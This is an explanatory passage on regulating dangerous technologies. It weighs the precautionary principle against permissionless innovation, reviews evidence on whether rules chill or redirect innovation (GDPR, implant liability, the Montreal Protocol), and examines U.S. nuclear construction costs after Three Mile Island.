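# Innovation and catastrophic risk in the regulation of dangerous technologies, including autonomous weapons

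## What does it mean to limit a dangerous technology in advance?

Governments regulate dangerous technologies, such as medicines, aircraft, explosives and nuclear reactors, to keep their benefits while preventing accidents and misuse. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules after products had harmed people. Deciding what to allow is harder when a new technology could bring large gains but might also cause a disaster of a kind that has never happened. A regulator who forbids it may give up cures, cheaper goods or better defences because of a danger that never existed, while one who allows it may learn only after the damage is done that the danger was real.

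A limit is any ban, moratorium, licence, cap or required safeguard that restricts making or using a technology. An advance rule is a limit that governments set before the technology has caused the harm they want to prevent. Arguments over advance rules began mostly in environmental policy and have since spread to genetic engineering and to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Critics say these rules stifle innovation, while defenders say some harms are so great that governments should not wait to learn from experience.

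### Kinds of rule

| Rule | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids making or using the technology, with no end date | Before harm |
| Moratorium | Forbids it for a time, usually while experts study the risk | Before harm |
| Licence | Forbids it until an authority approves the product or the user | Before harm |
| Safety standard | Allows it if the maker builds in certain safeguards or stays under a cap | Before harm |
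| Tax | Allows it at a price for each unit of the activity or its pollution | While the activity goes on |
| Withdrawal | Allows it, then takes it off the market when bad news comes in | After the first signs of harm |
| Liability | Allows it, and makes whoever causes harm pay the victims | After harm |

A standard can prevent further harm without being an advance rule. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Exhaust standards keep each new car from adding to the smog, but governments introduced them only after the smog had formed.

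Liability also works in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell named four factors that decide whether this is enough: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. The firm's ability to pay matters most for disasters. If a firm worth $100 million sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm to society is $100 million. But the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

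Regulation is limited by regulators' imperfect information about the risks they control. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Liability can also discourage useful activities. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compared liability, withdrawal and prior authorization for firms that learn about a product by trying it out. It recommended shielding activities from liability when they have large benefits for outsiders, and using liability to limit excessive experimentation when those benefits are small. A technology with large public benefits and a small chance of disaster is hard to manage through liability, which may deter good uses and still fall far short of covering the possible damage.

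### The rate and the direction of innovation

Innovation is the creation and spread of new products and methods. Its rate is how much of it there is, and its direction is what kind. A ban on one pesticide may end all work on it and lead the same chemists to look for a substitute. That would change the direction of innovation but might not change its rate.

Researchers usually measure innovation by patents, new products or adoption. Patent offices sort patents by technical field, so the yearly count gives a rough rate of innovation and each field's share gives a rough direction. However, firms keep many inventions secret, and many patents never lead to a product. Counts of new products, such as the medicines a regulator approves each year, come closer to what people can use, but a minor variant of an old drug may count as much as the first cure for a disease. Adoption figures, such as the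 share of farmers planting a new seed, show how far an invention has spread. They are important for judging limits because a rule can stop people from using a technology without restricting its invention.

These figures leave out products that nobody attempted because of a rule, so any estimate of how much innovation a rule prevented depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. They also don't distinguish harmful inventions from beneficial ones, so a patent on a nerve agent adds as much to the count as a patent on a vaccine.

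Defenders of precaution mostly emphasize its effect on the direction of innovation. Andy Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that precaution steers innovation rather than blocking it. He pictures technical change as a branching process in which holding back one branch gives another an advantage. On his account, restricting nuclear power favors renewable energy, and restricting genetically modified crops favors marker-assisted breeding (conventional breeding guided by genetic tests). This claim about direction is plausible, but the total amount of innovation may not stay the same, since the favored branch may produce less than the restricted one, or produce it later.

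### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is a harm so large, and so hard to reverse, that later gains or compensation cannot make up for it. A harm can be very large without being a catastrophe. According to an estimate in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. Nobody can compensate the dead, but because the harm came year by year, the country could see it and tighten its controls, an opportunity for correction that a catastrophe removes.

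The philosopher Rupert Read and colleagues set a much higher threshold. As LSE's *Risky Business* describes their view, precaution should settle an issue only when the potential harm is systemic and could end in total and irreversible ruin, such as extinction. They would leave risks that stay local and do not spread to ordinary risk management. The broader definition also covers disasters short of extinction, which makes it more useful for most real decisions. It is also vaguer, because a small country might never recover from a loss that a large one could absorb.

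### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. It took legal form in German environmental policy in the 1980s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The principle was partly a response to earlier warnings that had gone unheeded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link to lung disease.

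The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Governments may still delay for other reasons, for instance because a measure costs too much. Stirling writes that more states have accepted this wording than any other, including the United States, which has often been sceptical of precaution.

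The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the record of a meeting the network convened with other groups. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

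The Wingspread wording is stronger than Rio's in several ways. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. Wingspread also states that people should take precautions, whereas Rio states only that uncertainty does not excuse them from doing so. The shift in the burden of proof to the proponent probably matters most in practice, because when the evidence is thin, whoever has to prove something usually loses. However, the statement also requires an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action", and does not specify how much proof the proponent must provide. A licensing agency could comply by asking for reasonable evidence of safety, or by asking for near certainty and approving nothing.

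Precaution need not mean prohibition. Stirling points out that precaution concerns the reasons for intervening and leaves open what the regulator does, which may be to require labelling, monitor more closely or set up a compensation scheme.

### Experiment as the default

Opponents of precaution would instead require those who propose restrictions to justify them. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft from a 2004 Extropy Institute summit, Max More bases this requirement on the value of people's freedom to innovate. He would deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, count the benefits lost to a restriction against it, and consider restricting a technology only when its possible impact is both significantly likely and significantly severe. He objects that people who apply precaution imagine the worst case for a new technology while assuming that doing without it is harmless.

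More overstates the Wingspread statement when he rephrases it as a rule that would permit no new technology until science has proved that no harm will result. Much of the later dispute has been over this extreme version, which few governments have adopted as a general rule.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, framed the same dispute as "the permission question", whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He argues that the default should be "innovation allowed", and that society can deal with most problems if and when they appear. His main example is the internet. Until 1989 the rules prohibited commercial use of the network, and Thierer suggests that the people who wrote them could not imagine what opening it would bring. Nobody at the time could have measured what was lost by keeping it closed. RealClearPolicy's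 *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025) shows him still making the case.

Thierer accepts some advance rules. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that a ban is justified when its supporters can show that the risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He finds licensing of aircraft and medicines easier to defend than bans because it still allows new products, and he expects gene editing to need some advance controls.

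Both camps accept limits on some technologies but disagree about what evidence to require first. Thierer's test is hard to meet for a disaster without precedent. Supporters of a ban can sometimes show that such a disaster is possible and would be irreversible, but they can hardly show that it is highly probable or immediate, because there are no past cases to count. Philosophers call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people can name the outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. A government that applied the test strictly would act against familiar dangers and wait on unfamiliar ones, however severe. Acting on possibility alone, however, invites the objection that almost anything is possible.

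### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why waiting for better evidence may not help. Early on, when society could still control a technology, it does not know enough about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

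Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because they depend on how people build it, sell it and arrange their lives around it, and a prototype shows little of this. Sometimes the mechanism of harm is also unknown. Chemists regarded chlorofluorocarbons as harmless until Molina and Rowland found in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Before then, nobody could have estimated the probability of this harm because nobody had thought of it.

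The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over everyone, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is harder to control, partly because companies, workers and customers depend on it and will defend it.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. An entirely new factory process may still emit a pollutant that regulators have understood for decades, so they can foresee the harm well enough. Civil aviation is a complex system with rare and terrible failures, but a limited number of competent organisations run it and nearly everyone wants strict safety, which makes up for what engineers cannot predict. According to the same article, the dilemma is most severe when the mechanism of harm is new, when the danger depends mainly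 on how people and governments respond to the technology, or when the technology is a loose collection of capabilities under one name, such as nanotechnology or artificial intelligence.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later: many small units rather than a few huge ones, several technical options rather than one, and designs that tolerate mistakes. Economists have a related idea called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of these remedies.

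His advice works best when mistakes are survivable, because a society can then release a product, watch what happens and change course, which is roughly what More and Thierer also recommend. When a catastrophe is possible, the first clear evidence of danger may be the catastrophe itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. An early rule rests on poor knowledge of both the harms and the benefits, as the early internet shows, while a late rule rests on better knowledge but may come after the harm is done. People's views on when to act also depend on what they stand to gain or lose. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) gives the example of fossil fuel extraction, where companies gain from acting soon and do not bear the full burden of contamination, while people whose water is at risk do better if everyone waits until the harms are more certain.

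A moratorium gives people time to learn about a danger, but this helps only if they can learn about it without first taking the risk. When the United States paused funding for experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible, experts could do much of the work of assessing the risk by studying the viruses and the laboratories. It is harder to see what people would learn from a pause on a technology whose danger lies in how rival users respond to one another, because they will not respond until somebody deploys it.

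## Do rules reduce innovation or redirect it?

Much of the case against early limits is the claim that they destroy innovation. Thierer thinks a restriction can prevent inventions that nobody has yet imagined, while Stirling expects the effort to move to another branch of technology. Economists can test both claims when a rule covers some firms or products but not similar ones. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered group over the same years, before and after the rule. If patents on a restricted chemical rise from 10 to 30 a year while patents on a similar unrestricted one rise from 10 to 15, the estimated effect is 15 patents a year. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and a good comparison group is often hard to find.

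### The cost of complying

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how a general regulatory burden affects invention. They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Because firms that stay at 49 employees may differ from others in many ways, they also followed firms over time to see how they responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Larger export markets generally led firms to innovate more, but the effect was much weaker for those just below the threshold.

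The economists then fitted a model of economic growth to these patterns. In the model, the French rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profit. A simplified example shows how such a small tax can discourage a firm near the threshold from inventing. Suppose a firm makes ten equally profitable products and an eleventh would take it past 50 employees. If it adds the eleventh, it loses 2.6% of the profit on all eleven, which is about 29% of the profit from the new product, so its reward for inventing falls by 29%. A firm already over the threshold pays the tax on its existing products anyway, so its reward for one more falls by only 2.6%.

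The model estimates that the whole economy loses 5.7% of its innovation, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from lower innovation per firm. These estimates depend on the model being right, but the dip below the threshold is visible in the data.

The rules also changed the kind of innovation. Only incremental patents declined, meaning those that later patents rarely cited or whose text contained little that was new. A firm that is going to cross the threshold gains more by doing so with a big invention than with a small one, because the duties cost about the same either way. The remaining patents were also more often for automation, which saves labor.

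Other studies of labor law found different results from this one. As Aghion and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison of multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries found that strong job protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. Another study found more innovation in American states after they adopted job protection. Labor law is also a poor model for safety rules, because it makes being large expensive for firms without favoring safe products over dangerous ones.

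The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires developers to protect users' personal data and get consent to use it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps arriving each quarter then fell by 47.2%.

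The loss of new apps mattered more than the departure of existing ones, which had held an average of only 3.3% of the market. Developers knew how many people used their existing apps and could drop those that were not worth the cost of complying, but they had to guess how popular a new app would be. The use of each quarter's new apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers had guessed well, the regulation would have deterred mainly unpopular apps, and use would have fallen much less. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations also fell by 40%. Developers apparently could not predict which apps would succeed, so the regulation kept out future successes along with failures.

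The economists estimate that users' benefits from apps would be 32% lower in the long run, assuming the missing apps were a random selection. They did not put a value on all the privacy that people gained. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though it was already falling before the regulation.

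Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated ones on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the regulation took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop.

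This is a serious objection to the figure for departures. Apps that requested sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not, which is some evidence against it, but Google's enforcement of its own privacy policies could also explain that pattern. The figure for new apps is more reliable because, as Janßen and colleagues show, arrivals on Apple's store also fell by about half.

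Neither store provides a proper comparison group, because the regulation affected developers around the world. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The number of new apps had also begun to fall before May 2018. The economists had expected this, since developers knew the regulation was coming, but a market that was filling up would have shown much the same decline. The regulation probably caused part of the fall in new apps, but it is hard to say how much.

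### Lawsuits and unclear law

The app study included a survey of 650 German developers in 2019. Asked what made complying difficult, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% not knowing the details of the regulation. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was uncertain. The survey left out developers who had already quit, so it may understate the problem.

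Uncertainty about liability can do more damage, even though the product stays legal. In the 1980s, American makers of medical implants such as artificial joints and heart valves bought much of their plastic and silicone from large companies such as DuPont. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants, and patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers soon faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

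In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) examined how this affected other implants. They compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Implants brought in only a small part of the suppliers' revenue, so the suppliers lost little by leaving the market, but the implant makers could not work without the materials. DuPont's own patenting on polymers did not fall.

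Vitek's bankruptcy complicates Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The unpaid liability moved up the supply chain to a company that had sold a general-purpose material and warned device makers that it was not responsible for testing implants. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. It did not rise above its earlier path, which suggests that companies had given up the missing inventions rather than postponed them.

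Part of the 36% gap could come from companies that moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would widen the gap without reducing innovation overall. Galasso and Luo estimate that this effect was small. They also found that American implant makers' patenting fell relative to foreign makers', which had better access to other suppliers. They put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That figure does not subtract the injuries people avoided because fewer new implants reached the market.

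Lawsuits seem to do less lasting damage to innovation when they target the company that made the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms between 1995 and 2020. Lawsuits over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the defendants were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of that type. Competitors selling the same type also held back, though less. But the decline did not spread to other types of device, firms kept patenting at the same pace, and new products returned soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than the earlier ones. Still, a seven-year delay is a loss to patients who need a better device in the meantime.

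Liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In their own earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. One likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. In the implant case, liability reduced innovation because it was large and unpredictable and fell on suppliers who had little reason to stay in the market.

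### Research that moves toward safety

In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed image. The news and reports of similar accidents frightened patients and doctors. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patenting of safety features for radiation-based diagnostic devices, which protect against radiation, control the dose or detect malfunctions, rose afterwards by more than 100% relative to patenting of the devices' other features.

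The scare may also have discouraged work on the other features, which would exaggerate the rise, but the result held against comparison groups the scare was less likely to affect. Manufacturers also introduced more new products. Some changes were simple, such as alerts that warn the operator of a high dose. Others were more ambitious, such as reviving a long-shelved method of reconstructing images that was slower and gave poorer pictures but allowed far lower doses than adjusting existing machines could. According to the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large established companies were much quicker than small ones to bring out new products, so a shift toward safety may strengthen companies that already dominate a market.

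The scare affected innovation through demand rather than regulation. Hospitals carried out fewer high-radiation scans but replaced or upgraded their CT scanners sooner. A safety standard might push manufacturers in a similar direction by removing the more dangerous machines from the market, although the study does not test this. In the study's theoretical model, the effect on total innovation depends on how much safer the products could become. When existing products are far less safe than science allows, the new work on safety outweighs the work that firms abandon on riskier designs. Total innovation falls when products are already almost as safe as science allows.

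The best evidence that a limit can itself redirect research comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Some had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, but they stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023; published in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025), the economist Eugenie Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. The comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to the ozone layer.

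Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison chemicals would predict, an increase of almost 400%. However, close to 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, and this method counts them once for each. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single chemical and compared it with a mix of pollutants, weighted so that its patents had followed the same path before the treaty, a method known as synthetic control. By this method patents rose by about 135%, or 84 a year, which is the safer estimate to rely on.

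Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually over several years after governments signed the treaty. If chemical companies had already developed the substitutes and kept them secret, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor did. Patents also rose sharply for substitutes that had only industrial uses and that consumers never saw, which makes consumer pressure a less likely explanation. Of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

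The study is much better evidence about the direction of research than about its total amount. Three quarters of the organizations that patented CFC substitutes had never patented anything on the comparison chemicals, so the new work did not take away from research on those. But DuPont and its competitors may have cut back on other projects to pay for it, and the patent counts do not cover that.

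Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations they would otherwise have missed, and that the savings can sometimes more than cover the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Dugoua's results support the first part but do not test the second, because she counted patents and scientific articles rather than profits. Evidence from ordinary environmental rules is weaker. Galasso and Luo cite a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, which found that compliance standards increased firms' research spending but did not necessarily lead to more successful patent applications. Some of that spending may have gone toward meeting the standards rather than inventing.

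Porter did not think every legal burden had this effect. In 1990 he wrote that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, distinguish several interpretations of the precautionary principle and argue that each tends to require new methods, products or processes, though they concede that precaution can block particular innovations. Their argument is conceptual and uses examples to show that precaution and innovation are compatible, but it doesn't measure how often they go together. It also draws attention to innovation that patent counts can miss, since scientists may develop quicker or better ways of testing for harm when regulators demand evidence of safety.

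### Why some rules chill and others redirect

| Case | What firms faced | Clear goal for research | Alternative available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French labor law | Extra duties at 50 employees | No | Not applicable | 5.7% less innovation, all of it incremental |
| EU data rules | Compliance costs and unclear law | Partly | Partly, such as in-app purchases | New apps down 47%, for disputed reasons |
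| Implant suppliers | Large, unpredictable liability | No | Leaving the market | Implant patents down 36% |
| CT scare | Worried patients and hospitals | Yes, lower doses | Yes, a shelved technique | Safety patents up over 100% |
| Montreal Protocol | A schedule of cuts | Yes, chemicals that spare ozone | Known, but not yet practical | Substitute patents up 135% to 400% |

Fixed costs matter most for small projects. A large company can spread the cost of a lawyer or a data protection officer over millions of users, while someone with a small app may earn less than the advice costs. When success is hard to predict, a fixed cost also eliminates some projects that would have grown large. Exempting small firms would spare them the cost, but it also gives them a reason to stay small, as the French case shows. A requirement that grows gradually with size would avoid the sudden jump in cost when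 a firm outgrows the exemption.

Legal uncertainty adds to the cost because a firm cannot tell how much it will have to spend or whether that will be enough. The suppliers of implant materials could not have solved their problem with better research, because the danger lay in how other companies used their products. Chemical companies faced a stricter but clearer rule after Montreal. They knew the treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and could plan their research around that. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a company that invested in substitutes had less reason to fear that foreign competitors would undercut it with cheap CFCs.

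A clear goal makes it easier to turn that investment into useful work. Engineers can measure a scanner's radiation dose, and chemists knew that the chlorine in CFCs was the problem. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives the substitute HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Companies still had to find out whether substitutes were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt existing equipment.

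Whether a ban prompts innovation depends partly on the availability of substitutes. If a good one is already on sale, people switch to it and little research follows. This happened when the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed. If there is no prospect of a substitute, a ban only removes the product. Rules seem most likely to prompt innovation when researchers have promising candidates that nobody has had a good enough reason to develop.

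If a rule succeeds at first, governments may be able to make it stricter later. Dugoua argues that governments could not have agreed to a complete ban on CFCs in 1987. The first targets prompted research that lowered the expected cost of going further, and governments agreed to the ban in amendments signed in 1990 and 1992. On this account, a modest limit that firms believe governments will enforce can do more than an ambitious one that firms do not take seriously.

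These conclusions come from a few cases that differ in many ways, and none of the economists varied one feature of a rule while holding the others fixed. The evidence on costs and uncertainty is fairly consistent across several industries, but the claim about substitutes rests mostly on one treaty.

### From ordinary harms to catastrophes

Most of these studies concern ordinary harms, so they are an imperfect guide to catastrophes. After the public learned of the CT accidents, manufacturers made better machines. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Todt and Luján quote, concluded from this kind of history that "safety comes from use." Like Collingridge's advice, learning from use works best when mistakes are survivable.

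The case for letting more products enter the market also changes when a catastrophe is possible. In the app study, more entry was valuable because nobody could predict which apps would succeed, and failed apps did little harm. If a few products could be disastrous and nobody could predict which, more entry would also raise the chance of disaster. Suppose each new product has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% with 1,000 products and about 4.9% with 500. A rule that halved entry at random would therefore remove half of the successes and nearly half of the danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, which we can't learn from the economics of apps.

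Demand is also less likely to push companies toward safety when the risk is catastrophic. Hospitals paid for safer scanners because their own patients were at risk. The victims of a catastrophe may never have bought the product, and may live in another country or not yet be born. Buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect them, so a shift toward safer designs is more likely to need a rule.

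The data favor critics of regulation in one respect, because lost innovation shows up in counts of patents and new products, while a disaster that a rule prevented doesn't show up at all. In a study covering twenty years, a rule against a once-in-a-century disaster would probably appear to do only harm, even if it were worth having.

Ozone depletion is the case closest to a catastrophe, since it threatened people everywhere and would have been slow to reverse. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established, in March 1988, that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica. The large growth in research on alternatives is encouraging, but CFCs had an advantage that many dangerous technologies lack, because chemists could remove the harmful part of the molecule and keep most of what made it useful. That is harder when the same property makes a technology both useful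 and dangerous, as with an explosive. The Protocol also left people free to make refrigerators. Governments have sometimes come much closer to closing off a whole field, as some did with nuclear power, and then the same engineers may have no related product to improve.

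## What happened when nuclear power and genetic engineering were restricted?

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 no new plant began construction for thirty years. Critics of regulation often cite this as the clearest example of rules destroying a technology. Genetic engineering had nearly the opposite history. Biologists agreed to pause some of their own experiments in 1974, before anyone had been harmed, and the first drug made with genetic engineering reached patients in the early 1980s. More recently, scientists have called on one another not to build mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet.

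### Three Mile Island and the half-built plants

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation got out. Ted Nordhaus writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the average dose within 50 miles was about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies found no detectable harm to health. The institute supports nuclear power, but the dose figure comes from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

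The NRC paused reactor licensing, then introduced hundreds of new requirements for fire protection, backup cooling, containment and other areas. It applied them to plants already running or under construction, a practice called backfitting.

A new rule costs far more in the middle of a project than at the start. A builder who learns of a stricter standard for pipe supports before work begins can change a drawing, but one who learns of it later may have to tear out finished pipework while other crews wait and interest builds up on the money already spent. Requirements were already growing before the accident. The number of government guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count cited in Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* In the late 1970s, new earthquake requirements forced builders to use shock absorbers costing many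 thousands of dollars instead of pipe supports costing a few hundred, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Structural steel for a nuclear plant came to cost two to three times as much as steel of the same quality for an ordinary building, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules?

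The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a 2016 study in which Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. They used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

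The figure of 2.8 probably overstates the accident's effect, because costs were already climbing. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a typical plant cost about $430 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest, an increase of about 13% a year. At that rate, a plant finished in 1983 would have cost about $1,890 per kilowatt. Utilities expected the plants they were still building in 1983 to cost $1,880 on average. The match is partly luck, since utilities tended to underestimate their costs and the trend need not have continued. But it suggests that the accident mainly prolonged an existing rise in costs.

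Nordhaus reasonably replies that regulation was also driving the earlier rise. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing had to take full account of a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years while officials rewrote their rules, and reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. So the rise before 1979 is evidence that the accident alone wasn't to blame, but regulation could still be. But 25% is a small part of an increase that more than doubled costs in seven years.

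*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. This figure shows where the money went but not why, though it is often cited as evidence against regulation. The government database behind it listed many reasons for the rise, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, inflexible quality checks and poor morale, but did not show how much each contributed.

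Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor, became more expensive. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety officials and inspections interrupting the work. They attributed another 30% or so to research and redesign, some of which was also for safety, and the remaining 40% to declining performance on site that no regulation directly required. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so the share due to safety interruptions may be different for the rest of the plant.

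Productivity, measured as the amount of material installed per hour of labor, fell throughout the period. It dropped by about 14% in American construction as a whole and fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction, where it dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. Both new rules and bad management can cause this kind of disorder.

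Pairs of near-identical plants help to separate the two. Florida Power & Light finished one reactor at St. Lucie in 1976 and a second in 1983. The company intended them to be the same apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in management, and the second cost about 50% more. In a similar pair built by Commonwealth Edison, the second cost about 90% more. Both increases are large but far short of 2.8 times. Among plants still under construction in 1983, all under the same federal rules, the most expensive cost over four times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest. Companies that had built reactors before had lower costs, as did those putting several on one site.

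### Did regulation kill the American industry?

Utilities had other reasons to stop building nuclear plants. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, so companies that had planned for fast growth had more capacity than they needed. They canceled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, and 40% of the cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016, *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*). *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a report with cost data ending in 1976, already called the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

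Weak demand does not explain why utilities kept planning coal plants. The cost of a coal plant roughly tripled, while that of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. Construction times barely changed for coal plants but roughly doubled for nuclear plants, and a company that cannot predict whether a plant will take six years or twelve has trouble matching it to demand. Koomey and colleagues criticize Lovering's team for leaving out interest, an omission that makes delays look cheaper than they were. Their criticism strengthens part of the case against regulation. In one Office of Technology Assessment example, interest and rising component prices add 30% to the real cost of a plant that takes eight years to build and 48% to one that takes twelve.

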